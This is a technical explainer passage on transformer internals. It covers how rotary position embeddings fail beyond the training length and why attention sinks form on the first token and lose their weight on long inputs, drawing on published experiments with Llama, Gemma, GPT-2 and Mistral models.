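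To test whether the gap matters, Wang and colleagues built synthetic tasks in which the next token is equally hard to work out at every position. If a model succeeds up to the training length and fails beyond it, the cause is therefore the new positions rather than later tokens depending on more text. Models with rounded periods did better at new positions on these tasks. Rounding does not help the slow pairs, so they combined it with frequency scaling. Adding rounding to YaRN also improved its results on ordinary long texts.

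At the training lengths of real language models, the gaps between new angles and those seen in training are very small. Once a pair has completed a turn, every later angle is within half its per-token rotation of an angle seen in training. For the slowest pair in Llama 2 that completes a turn during training, that is less than 0.05 degrees. The fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, but its many turns fill in the circle. At position 4,096, for example, its angle is within 0.004 degrees of its angle at position 3,386. Differences this small can hardly explain a collapse. The gaps are wider when training sequences are short, as in Wang and colleagues' 64-token example.

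Even with rounding, every new distance brings a new combination of familiar angles. Each fast pair repeats its own angles, but the pairs together return to the same combination only after the least common multiple of their periods, which exceeds 7 × 10⁵¹ tokens for Llama 2. Since the score is a sum with one term per pair, these new combinations need not do harm, and the same is true of most distances within the training length.

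On the unsafe side, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, look at the signs of the sines and cosines. With q₁ and q₂ for the query's two coordinates and k₁ and k₂ for the key's, the contribution of one pair before scaling is

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos Δθ + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin Δθ.

The brackets depend on content, and the sine and cosine depend on distance. Until a pair has made a quarter turn, neither the sine nor the cosine is negative. The slowest pairs stay within that quarter turn throughout training, so the model is never trained with either of their brackets multiplied by a negative number. After a quarter turn the cosine becomes negative, and content that used to raise a key's score now lowers it. Liu, Yan and colleagues had identified similar thresholds two years earlier, noting that a pair produces negative cosines only after a quarter turn, negative sines only after a half turn,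 and its complete range of values only after a full turn.

In Llama 3, the sign argument applies to pairs 42 to 63, which make less than a quarter turn within 8,192 tokens. The cosine is negative for four of these 22 pairs at 16,384 tokens and for seven at 32,768. For the slowest pair, it would take about 640,000 tokens to turn negative. So the effect of a content match on the score does change, but the change is spread over a wide range of lengths.

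*Beyond Real* adds a second set of attention heads that share the original heads' parameters but rotate each query by a further quarter turn. The shared parameters are therefore trained on both signs, and a pair needs only half a period to cover its full range. The paper reports that perplexity grows more slowly past the supported length in models with 376 and 776 million parameters trained this way. The additional heads also change the model in other ways, so this result alone is weak evidence for the sign argument.

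### Why a collapse and not a mild error

Unseen angles explain why scores between distant tokens go wrong, but they are not enough to explain why the whole model breaks down. In an input twice the training length, only a quarter of query-key pairs are further apart than any in training. The other three quarters have relative rotations that occurred in training.

Chen and colleagues report that a model trained on 2,048 tokens cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. Every long training sequence contains tokens 100 positions apart, so the rotation angles between the question and the evidence are not new. The failure must come from elsewhere in the input or from earlier layers.

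One way unseen angles can distort attention is through the softmax, which divides a fixed total weight among all keys. For the query at position 3,000, about a third of the keys are at distances not seen in training. Suppose the key with the evidence normally gets half the weight and the rest is spread evenly. If unseen angles raise the scores of the distant third by 3 points each, their weight before normalisation grows twentyfold, and the evidence's share drops from 50 percent to 12 percent, even though its own score has not changed. A drop like this happens only if the errors are large and mostly upward, and the formula doesn't guarantee either.

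Distortion can also spread from layer to layer. In the *HoPE* experiments, abnormal scores in the first layer preceded disorder in the later ones. A later layer computes its queries and keys from the output of earlier layers, so it can receive vectors unlike any in training, even for tokens that are close together. Tang and colleagues caution that their own method, which maps all distances back to trained ones, keeps the rotation angles familiar but does not guarantee the same for the model's internal vectors.

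The speed of the failure is also hard to explain. Cosines change smoothly, and in Llama 3 no incomplete pair turns by more than about 4 degrees in 100 tokens. Attention scores should therefore be almost normal just past the training length, which fits the observation that perplexity does not rise for a short stretch. But performance collapses by the time the context reaches two to four times the training length, so something must amplify the gradual drift in scores.

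A model with RoPE can fail even when training has covered every angle between a query and a key. Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, trained small models on 768 tokens. Six of the eight layers use RoPE and attend only to the latest 256 tokens, while the other two use full attention and no position embedding. In the RoPE layers, a query and a key are therefore never more than 255 tokens apart, whatever the input length. Perplexity on held-out text still rose to 62.9 at 16,000 tokens. When Huo and Li changed the frequencies so that every pair of dimensions completes a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, perplexity stayed at 7.15.

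The attention score depends only on the difference between two positions, so in exact arithmetic a larger absolute angle does not change it. Huo and Li nevertheless blame absolute rotation angles that training never reached. Rounding errors at large angles or the interaction between the two kinds of layer might matter, but the experiment does not separate these possibilities. It does show that changing the frequencies can repair a model even when training had covered all its relative angles, so such a repair does not prove that unseen angles caused the failure.

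A small error in the scores would do the most damage if it affected a key that many heads depend on, such as the first token. The first token is further from every query than any other token, so it is always the first to reach an unseen angle. The head in Gemma 7B that attends to it by default seems to rely on the slow pairs to do so.

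## Why do models give so much attention to the first token?

Models give the first token so much attention mainly because it is a harmless place for attention heads to put unneeded weight. A head's weights must sum to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head adds some tokens' values to its output. It can keep that addition small by putting nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The first token is a convenient choice because, under the causal mask, it is the only one that every query can attend to.

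The head in Gemma 7B that detects apostrophes works this way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that, among the head's value vectors, the start marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. The head therefore changes a token's vector strongly when an apostrophe precedes it and hardly at all otherwise. Other heads are inactive on whole kinds of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia articles.

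### Testing the need for a harmless target

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, changing one feature at a time. They measured the share of heads in which the first token's attention weight, averaged over all queries, exceeds 0.3, and later papers adopted this measure. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 64-token input would give the first token an average weight of 0.07. In the standard model, 18 percent of heads exceeded the threshold.

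They then gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key, which passed the threshold in 73 percent of heads, while the first token passed it in none. The loss on held-out text barely changed (3.72 against 3.73). When they replaced the zero value with longer and longer fixed vectors, the sink moved back to the first token. At the greatest length, the extra key was the sink in 1.5 percent of heads and the first token in 26 percent. A head can thus use any key that is always available as its sink, provided its value does not disturb the output.

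Gu and colleagues also removed the constraint that weights sum to one by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each key a weight between zero and one regardless of the other keys. Sinks formed in only 0.4 percent of heads, and the loss was slightly lower, at 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that the weights again added up to one, sinks returned in 30 percent of heads. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid without this division reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45 to 2.5 percent, with a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07. These results suggest that models whose weights must sum to one tend to learn sinks, but that good language modelling does not require them.

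Ran-Milo proved that, for one kind of task, a model with softmax attention has to give heavy attention to the first token. Each input consists of a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero.

The core of the argument involves only the first few positions. The start token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value must be nearly zero. An ordinary token in second place must also output zero, and it divides its weight between the start token and itself. Either it puts nearly all its weight on the start token, or its own value is nearly zero too. If ordinary tokens had values near zero, the trigger could not output their average, so the second token must put nearly all its weight on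 the start token.

Ran-Milo extended this to every position without a trigger and showed that, as the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches one. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. An attention layer that uses the ReLU function (which sets negative scores to zero) instead of softmax can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the start token. The theorem shows that sinks need not be an accident of training, but the proof covers only models made entirely of attention layers, and a full transformer might have other ways to produce a zero.

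### Sinks as protection against too much mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that switching heads off also helps the model as a whole, by limiting how much the vectors of different tokens are mixed. Attention averages these vectors, and each layer averages vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. In a deep model with a long input, the vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.

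To show how a sink slows this down, they derived an upper bound on how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j at the output. The bound is a constant times a sum over all the paths information can take from i to j, one layer at a time. Each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If every head puts 80 percent of its weight on the first token, 20 percent remains for the other tokens, and the contribution of a path with three moves between those tokens shrinks to 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of what it would be without the sink. The bound ignores one effect of changing a token, the resulting change in the attention weights.

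A test on Gemma 7B was consistent with the argument. Barbero and colleagues changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change altered the vectors of other tokens much more when the input had no start marker. However, a model trained only on text with a start marker may behave abnormally without it for other reasons.

If sinks counter mixing, models trained on longer inputs should need more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, cut into sequences of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token sequences formed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer sequences formed many more, although all the models reached similar losses. Larger models should also need more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80 percent of their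 attention rose from 46 percent in the 8B model to 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model.

The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than the evidence for an effect of length. Gu and colleagues compared models within five families and found that attention sinks clearly increased with size only in Pythia, a family of openly documented research models. Their lower threshold for counting a sink may hide a trend in some families, since Llama 2 7B and 13B both had sinks in about 92 percent of heads.

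*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a rival view, in which the sink is a staging area where the model stores information to retrieve later. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and replacing these vectors with zero made little difference to the model. Others had value vectors of ordinary length and added the same vector to many tokens at once.

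In image transformers, however, every part of the image can attend to every other, so a sink can collect information from the whole input. The first token of a language model receives nothing from the text that follows it, so it could pass on at most a constant vector. Its value vector is short, which suggests that in most heads it passes on very little. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) also concludes that sinks in language models stabilise the computation without carrying content.

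### How the first token becomes different

To use the first token as a sink, a model must recognise it, which is harder to explain in models with RoPE because RoPE adds no position signal to the token's vector. This recognition happens in the first few layers. Each token has a hidden state, which is a running total. Every layer adds the output of attention to it, then the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Before attention and again before the feed-forward network, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard size.

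The causal mask creates the initial difference between the first token and later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head outputs that token's own value. Every later token receives an average of its own value and earlier ones, which is smaller and less variable. If a token spreads its weight evenly over n unrelated values, the variance of the average is 1/n of the variance of a single value.

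Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, worked out the effect for values that have a common direction. Suppose all values have length one and the squared cosine of their angle with that direction is a. The expected squared length of a weighted average is then

a + (1 − a) × (sum of the squared attention weights).

For the first token, the sum of the squared weights and the squared length are both one. With a = 0.5 and four equal weights, the sum is 0.25 and the squared length falls to 0.625. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured average length of the attention output declined similarly, from 0.87 for the first token to 0.66 eight places later and 0.59 after 64 places.

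The feed-forward networks turn this modest difference into an enormous one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the process in Llama 2 7B. A few neurons in an early feed-forward network have unusually large weights. One of them, neuron 7,890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. Its output produces extreme values, known as massive activations, in a few coordinates of the hidden state. In the next layer, the attention weight on the first token suddenly rises.

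After the first few layers, the first token's hidden state barely depends on which token it is. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues found that after two layers this hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction for all inputs, even those without a start marker. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary develop massive activations when they come first.

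Peng and colleagues argue that the direction is constant because an unmixed attention output keeps its direction more reliably than a mixture does, but their own formula implies the opposite. Averaging cancels what is individual about each value and preserves the common direction, so the outputs of later tokens should resemble each other more. Li and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B, where the first token's attention output varied most across random inputs. The early signal is therefore more likely to be the unusual size of the part that averaging would cancel, and the feed-forward networks more likely produce the constant direction.

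Massive activations give the first token an almost fixed key and value. After normalisation, one coordinate of its hidden state in Llama 2 7B is 263 times as large as the average coordinate. Multiplying such a vector by the key or value matrix gives little more than a multiple of one row of that matrix. Training can therefore adjust the first token's key and value by changing one row of each matrix, with little effect on other tokens. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value were much shorter than those of other tokens, although its hidden state was much longer.

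### Creating a sink elsewhere

If the first token becomes a sink because no other tokens are mixed into it, then preventing mixing at another token should make that token a sink too. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. Later tokens could still attend to it as usual, and it became a new sink. The same happened in Llama 3 8B.

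A second experiment left the mask alone and changed the token's attention output. Multiplying the output's deviation from the average output by a larger factor made the token receive more attention. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so the effect depends on how far the output is from the average rather than on its length alone.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* observes that full stops and line breaks attend heavily to themselves in several heads, whatever comes before them. Their attention outputs in those heads then contain almost nothing from other tokens, and, like the first token, they can develop massive activations and attract attention.

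*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually attribute attention sinks to massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) presents sinks as a consequence of massive activations rather than of the softmax. The experiments by Gu and colleagues don't support that contrast. Their models with an extra key and a zero value had strong sinks without massive activations, because the architecture already supplied the constant key. Their sigmoid models, whose attention weights didn't have to sum to one, developed neither sinks nor massive activations. It seems that the softmax creates the need for a sink, and massive activations are one way to turn an ordinary token into one. The remedy in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* weakened the sink but did not remove it.

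### A short key or a well-aligned one?

An attention score is proportional to the length of the key, so a key much shorter than the others seems unlikely to get high scores. Two papers that studied Llama 3 8B give different explanations for how such a key can still get them.

Gu and colleagues attribute the first token's high attention score to the angle between its key and the query. They split each score into the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For the first key, the product of lengths was small, but the cosine was so much larger than for other keys that the score was still the highest. Wertheimer and colleagues instead attribute the high score to the key's short length. They found that queries and keys mostly lie in opposing regions, so the typical score is negative. A very short key has a score near zero with any query, which is higher than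 the typical score.

The measurements are compatible, since both papers found that the first key is short and has the highest score. The explanations differ on what the key's direction contributes. If only the key's length mattered, the key could point in any direction.

The first key's shortness and its angle to the query can both increase its share of attention. Suppose there are 1,000 other keys, each with a score of −4. If the first key's shortness keeps its score at zero, it gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of each other key, but only 5 percent of the total. If a favourable angle then raises its score to +4, its share becomes 75 percent.

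When the first key's score is positive, the key's short length doesn't help, because a longer key in the same direction would score higher. Li and colleagues found such heads in Llama 2 7B. In the layer where the sink first appears, the queries in some heads shared a main direction with the first key, and the first key's score was positive for nearly all tokens. The angle between query and key must therefore matter in those heads. In heads where the first key's score is near zero, the account by Wertheimer and colleagues may be enough. Lengthening the first key without changing its direction would show which case applies to a given head, but neither paper reports such a test.

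### Do sinks depend on rotary embeddings?

Sinks do not require RoPE. Gu and colleagues trained the same small model with six ways of handling position. Sinks formed in 18 percent of heads with RoPE, 20 percent with no position embedding (NoPE), 21 percent with ALiBi, and 33 percent when either sinusoidal or learned position vectors were added to the input. The model with learned penalties for relative distance had the most, at 36 percent, but it trained badly.

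The causal mask is enough to produce attention sinks. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) examined two-layer attention networks without position embeddings, using data in which no position was special. The sink formed on the first token under a causal mask, but on the whole opening group of tokens when the mask let that group attend to one another.

These experiments show that a model can learn a sink without RoPE, but a model trained with RoPE might still rely on RoPE to form one. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in five existing models, using 64-token inputs without a start marker. In one experiment, they rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. In another, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself. The figures are the percentages of heads in which the token was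 a sink.

| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key rotated to a random position | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93 | 93 | 1 | 84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92 | 91 | 0 | 74 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82 | 79 | 0 | 51 |
| Pythia 1B | 73 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 4 | 15 |

Changing the rotation hardly affected the sink in the first four models, but removing the mixing created a new sink in all four. Both changes had weak effects on Mistral.

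The title is somewhat stronger than the first experiment can support. On a 64-token input, the key moves by at most 63 places. That scrambles the fast rotation pairs, but a pair that needs 4,096 tokens or more for a full turn rotates by less than 6 degrees. So the sink does not depend on the fast pairs, but it could still depend on the slow ones staying near their usual angles. Kiya and colleagues also changed the rotation of only the key, not the queries, which they list as a limitation. The experiment shows that RoPE does not mark the first token as special, but it does not test whether RoPE can destroy an existing sink over thousands of tokens.

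Inputs that repeat a single token provide further evidence that the difference comes from mixing. The average of identical values is the same value, so mixing changes nothing at any position, just as at the first token. Kiya and colleagues found massive activations at all positions of such inputs in Llama 3.2 3B. When they inserted one different token near the beginning, only the positions before it kept their massive activations. The effect was weaker in Mistral and Pythia and depended on the tokens used.

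Gu and colleagues found that on repeated tokens, the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 92 to 0 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 99 to 0 percent in Llama 3 8B. They proved that without position vectors added to the input, identical opening tokens must have identical hidden states, whether the model uses RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding. No single token therefore stands out. GPT-2 XL, which adds a learned vector for each position, kept sinks in 62 percent of heads. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports the same contrast between GPT-2 and two other models, Llama 2 and Bloom, which uses ALiBi.

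### The role of the start marker

Llama and Mistral models can learn to recognise the start marker as well as the first position. Kiya and colleagues swapped the marker with the token at position 16. In Llama 2 7B, 92 percent of heads then had a sink at the first position and 76 percent had one at the marker. In Mistral, the effect stayed mostly with the marker, where 64 percent of heads had a sink, compared with 17 percent at the first position.

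Peng and colleagues found that removing the marker in Llama models weakened the sink in the first two layers but left it almost unchanged from the third layer on. In Mistral, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 87 to 2 percent. They attribute this drop to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited range of recent text, so the first token soon falls outside that range. Results from Gu and colleagues count somewhat against this explanation, because their small models still formed sinks on the first token of the input when trained with a sufficiently large window.

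Training data also affect what the model relies on. When Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, 91 percent of its heads had sinks there. When they removed the marker at test time, almost no heads had sinks, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900). A model trained without a fixed marker had sinks in 65 percent of its heads whether or not the marker was present at test time, and its loss hardly changed. Gu and colleagues moved the sink by putting a fixed token in second or third place throughout training.

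Losing the sink at the first position is not always so damaging. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Mistral's first token was no longer a sink without the marker, but the model's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. These texts had at most 64 tokens, too few for much harmful mixing, and other tokens may have taken over part of the first token's role.

### Different circuits for the same result

GPT-2 produces its sink differently. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the version with 124 million parameters and found that the first feed-forward network turns the learned vector for position one into massive activations in three coordinates. The key matrices convert these into a key that aligns with the query bias, a learned vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. The bias therefore raises the first token's score for every query.

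On 40-token inputs, the average attention weight from later tokens to the first was 0.563. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first token's position vector with the second's, the weight fell to 0.017. Erasing the first token's identity made almost no difference (0.561). Removing the query bias reduced the weight to 0.251, and blocking the three coordinates in the key matrices reduced it to 0.367, so other components must contribute.

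After GPT-2's position vectors were exchanged, the sink almost disappeared, even though the first token still attended only to itself. Having no information mixed in from other tokens is therefore not enough to make a token a sink in every model. The model must also have learned to detect and amplify that signal, and GPT-2 learned to use the position vector instead. No single component that GPT-2 uses is necessary in all models, since many models with sinks have no query bias, and others have no feed-forward networks or no position embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that models learn to build sinks from whatever components they have, so a fix that works in one model may fail in another.

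In models with RoPE, the first token's hidden state depends only on the token itself, so its value and unrotated key are the same whether 100 or 100,000 tokens follow. If the first token loses attention on a long input, the cause must therefore be the rotation, the later tokens' queries and keys, or the number of tokens that share the attention.

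## Why does the first token lose its attention on long inputs?

The first token seems to lose its attention because other tokens' scores rise, not because its own score falls. Wertheimer and colleagues reached this conclusion by measuring queries and keys before and after rotation in the chat version of Llama 3 8B, using Wikipedia text. They checked some of the results in Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. In their account, a head's queries and keys form two separate clusters, which keeps most scores negative. A first token with a score near zero therefore gets the most attention. On long inputs, rotation makes the clusters overlap, and some keys then score above zero, which reduces the first token's share of attention.

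### Two separate clusters

Wertheimer and colleagues found that, in all three models, a head's keys point in similar directions before rotation, so the cosine of the angle between two of them is usually close to 1. The same is true of its queries, but they point in a different direction from the keys, and the average cosine between a query and a key is slightly negative. This differs from the common picture of attention as a search for nearest neighbours, in which queries and keys scatter around the same centre. In that picture, a typical query and key would be at right angles and have a score near zero, and only a matching key would score high.

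A slightly negative cosine between a query and a key can produce a strongly negative score when the vectors are long. If the product of their lengths, divided by √d, is 60, a cosine of −0.2 gives a score of −12.

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a typical score of −12 works as well for a head as a typical score of zero. The lower score also gives the head a simple default, since the short first key receives most of the weight until a relevant token's key scores higher. With 8,000 other keys at −12 and the first key at zero, a matching key with a score of 3 gets 95 percent of the weight.

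Average cosines could hide a more complicated shape, so Wertheimer and colleagues also looked at singular values. The keys of a head form a matrix with one row per token. The square of its first singular value is the most of the keys' total squared length that lies along any single direction. In Llama 3 before rotation, this direction accounted for more than 75 percent of the total on average, with individual heads ranging from about half to nearly all.

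Two other papers found similar geometry. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance from the current token, and found that their queries and keys, before rotation, lie almost along a single direction. The hidden states and the weight matrices span many more directions, so this pattern arises only when the model multiplies them together.

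Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, projected queries and keys from 2,000-token samples onto the two directions in which they varied most. The projections formed two opposite groups in models with ordinary attention, but not in models that add a learned sink score to the softmax or multiply each head's output by a learned gate. The groups therefore seem to form because the first token has to serve as a sink, although the models also differ in other ways.

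### How rotation mixes the clusters

Rotary embeddings rotate keys at different positions by different angles, so keys that pointed in the same direction before rotation no longer do afterward. Wertheimer and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two keys, or between two queries, fell after rotation and kept falling as the input grew.

Within the training length, rotation made the cosine between queries and keys more negative, which separated the clusters further. The cosine began to rise only beyond the training length, which is 2K tokens for OLMo and 8K for Llama 3 and Gemma. A one-billion-parameter model that Wertheimer and colleagues trained on inputs of 4K tokens had its turning point at 4K. Since the turning point moves with the training length, it must depend on what the model learned and not on the rotation formula alone.

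A single rotation pair shows how this can happen. Pair 40 in Llama 3 needs about 22,900 tokens for a full turn. Suppose a typical query and key start 115 degrees apart in this pair, and the angle widens with distance. The cosine of the angle is −0.42 for neighbouring tokens, reaches −1 at a distance of about 4,100 tokens, and returns to −0.44 at the training length of 8,192. It becomes positive at about 9,900 tokens and reaches +1 at about 15,600. The pair therefore lowers the score at every distance seen in training, but raises it by its full amplitude before the input reaches twice the training length. The dominant pair that Karypis and colleagues found when they let training adjust the frequencies has a similar effect.

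Other measurements on Llama 3 also changed near the training length. Rotation reduced the first singular value gradually on inputs of up to 4K tokens, but much faster on inputs longer than 8K. The largest score per query rose steadily with input length. *LM-Infinite* had reported a similar rise in Llama 2, where the largest scores became much higher once the input exceeded the training length of 4K.

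The most direct evidence comes from the attention weight on the first token in Llama 3. This weight varied widely between heads but stayed stable up to 8K tokens, then fell sharply and approached zero as the input grew. When Wertheimer and colleagues calculated the weights from unrotated queries and keys, the first token's share stayed roughly constant at all lengths, and the largest score per query also stopped rising.

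Wertheimer and colleagues ran Llama 3 normally and calculated attention from the queries and keys of that run, once before rotation and once after. (Removing the rotation from the model itself would have disrupted all later layers.) Both calculations therefore use the same text, vectors and number of tokens. The unrotated version kept the attention sink, so neither the larger number of tokens alone nor abnormalities in the queries and keys before rotation can explain its loss.

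The unrotated weights are an imperfect control because the model wasn't trained with them. Even within the training length, the first token gets a smaller share of attention without rotation, probably because rotation moves the clusters further apart at those distances.

Wertheimer and colleagues also show projections in which two tight groups merge into one cloud at 65,536 tokens. The projections exaggerate the effect on any one query, because the score between two nearby tokens does not depend on how far both have rotated. The largest score per query and the weight on the first token are therefore better evidence.

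### The stable-rank theorem

Wertheimer and colleagues proved that rotation eventually spreads any sufficiently tight cluster. The theorem measures the spread by the stable rank of the matrix of keys (or of queries):

stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value).

The stable rank is 1 if all the keys lie along one line through the origin, and d if they spread equally in all d directions.

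The theorem assumes that, before rotation, every key is a multiple of the same vector v, which has length one. The lengths of the keys must stay within fixed limits, and their squares must not fluctuate too much from one token to the next. Let αᵢ be the length of the part of v that lies in rotation pair i, so that the squares of all the αᵢ sum to one. Before rotation, the stable rank is 1. After rotation, as the number of tokens n goes to infinity, it approaches

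2 / (largest αᵢ²),

which is between 2 and d. The lower limit applies if v lies entirely in one pair, because the rotated keys then fill a plane. The upper limit applies if v is spread evenly over all the pairs.

Rotation does not change the length of any key. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared key lengths, so rotation does not change that sum either. The rest of the proof is to find the largest squared singular value after rotation.

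Within pair i, the key at position j points at an angle of jθᵢ, measured from the direction of v in that pair. Its squared component along that direction is proportional to

cos²(jθᵢ) = ½ + ½ cos(2jθᵢ).

Summed over all positions, the constant half grows in proportion to n. The cosines cancel each other, so their sum never exceeds 1/sin θᵢ, however long the input is. The products between different pairs cancel in the same way. For large n, each pair therefore spreads its share of the squared length, αᵢ², equally over the two directions of its plane. A single direction can hold at most half of the largest αᵢ². Dividing the total by this maximum gives the formula.

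The condition on key lengths is too strict for real text, where the lengths of neighbouring keys can differ irregularly. The conclusion probably holds without this condition, because irregular differences unrelated to the rotation should also average out. Wertheimer and colleagues expect a similar result when the keys only roughly follow one direction, but they leave the proof to future work.

A greater limitation is that the theorem concerns infinitely long inputs. For the slowest pair in Llama 3, 1/sin θ is about 407,000, so the cosines cancel well only on inputs much longer than that many tokens. For the products between the two slowest pairs, the figure is about 3.6 million. At 65,536 tokens, the theorem therefore hardly describes the slowest pairs, though it describes the fast ones well.

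The theorem also doesn't involve the training length, so it cannot explain why the sink fails just beyond it. Fast pairs complete many turns in training, and models work well with keys that have already spread in those pairs. When the sink fails depends on the slower pairs and on the phases the model has learned for them.

### How a few keys can drain the sink

In a head where the first token scores 0 and every other key scores −12, each other key gets e⁻¹², or about 0.000006, times the first token's weight. If the scores overlap, so that a few of those keys also score 0, each of them gets as much weight as the first token, which greatly reduces the sink's share of attention.

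| Other keys | Keys with a score of 0 | Keys with a score of −12 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0.95 |
| 64,000 | 0 | 64,000 | 0.72 |
| 64,000 | 1 | 63,999 | 0.42 |
| 64,000 | 10 | 63,990 | 0.09 |
| 64,000 | 640 | 63,360 | 0.0016 |

Increasing the number of keys eightfold lowers the first token's weight from 0.95 to 0.72. Raising the scores of 1 percent of the keys then lowers the weight to below 0.002. The average score in the last row is −11.88, so the average would barely show the change.

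Fu and colleagues give a formula for how this affects the head's output. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, that output is the weighted average of the other values, multiplied by one minus the first token's weight. In the first row, that factor is 0.05, so the head is almost inactive. In the last row, it is more than 0.99, and the head adds a mixture of mostly irrelevant values at nearly full strength.

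The example also helps explain why models fail abruptly although rotation changes each score smoothly. The softmax can turn a moderate drift in many scores into the loss of the sink. Suppose an input has 16,000 other keys, and their scores all rise from 12 below the first token's score to 8 below it. The first token's weight falls from 0.91 to 0.16, even though every other key still scores far below it.

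### Can rotation lower the first token's own score?

Rotation also changes the angle between a query and the first key, but the key's short length limits how much this can matter. Since rotation leaves both lengths unchanged, the score can never be above

|query| × |first key| / √d,

or below minus that amount.

In the earlier example, this product was 60 for an ordinary key. If the first key is a tenth as long, its score stays between −6 and 6. A change of 0.2 in the cosine then moves the first key's score by only 1.2 points, compared with 12 for an ordinary key. In a head with 64,000 other keys that each score −12, a 1.2-point drop in the first key's score would reduce its weight from 0.72 to 0.43. This loss is much smaller than the collapse that occurs when the scores of a few hundred keys rise.

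The limit protects the first token less in heads where its key draws attention because of its direction, a pattern Gu and colleagues observed in Llama 3 8B. In such a head, rotation could lower the first token's score from clearly positive to zero or below. The size of the drop depends on which dimension pairs the query and key align in. An alignment in the slowest pair would persist at 65,536 tokens, while one in pair 40 would reverse within 12,000.

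*SinkRouter* (2026) also infers from the short length of the first keys that queries are probably aligned with them. However, if most other scores are negative, a score near zero would be enough for a first key to receive high attention.

### An independent study of obtuse angles

In *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Shen, Yin and colleagues examined the same problem one rotation pair at a time. They calculated the share of pairs in which the query and key arrows are more than 90 degrees apart before rotation. Such a pair lowers the score of nearby tokens, but as the distance grows, rotation can bring the arrows together, and the pair then raises the score.

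In the post's sample of one random query and key from each of eight heads in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, between 20 and 52 percent of the angles were obtuse, depending on the head. In one head, the share was 6 percent among the fastest 16 pairs and 63 percent among the slowest 16. Those slow pairs take about 3,100 to 27,000 tokens to make half a turn. Many of them therefore lower the score at short distances and can raise it at distances beyond the model's training length of 4,096 tokens.

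Shen and colleagues suspect that perplexity rises on long inputs because of heads that have both a high score before rotation and many obtuse angles. They compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained further to extend its context from 8K to 64K tokens. In the head with the highest score before rotation, the original model's scores decayed with distance only up to 8K, while the extended model's decayed up to 16K, the longest distance tested. The extended model also had fewer obtuse angles across all 32 heads and 6,080 combinations of query and key.

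These results support the idea that pairs lowering attention scores in training can raise them on longer inputs. They are weaker evidence about the sink, because the study did not measure the first token's attention weight and took most of its examples from the first layer, before the sink forms. The extended model also used a base of 8 million instead of 500,000, so its slow pairs rotate less over 16K tokens. This could have preserved the decay even with the same number of obtuse angles.

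The first-layer figures also differ from the clusters that Wertheimer and colleagues describe. Seven of the eight examples from Llama 2 had positive scores before rotation, some of them large. Eight examples are too few to establish a model's typical score, but they illustrate that an average over all layers and heads may not describe every layer or head.

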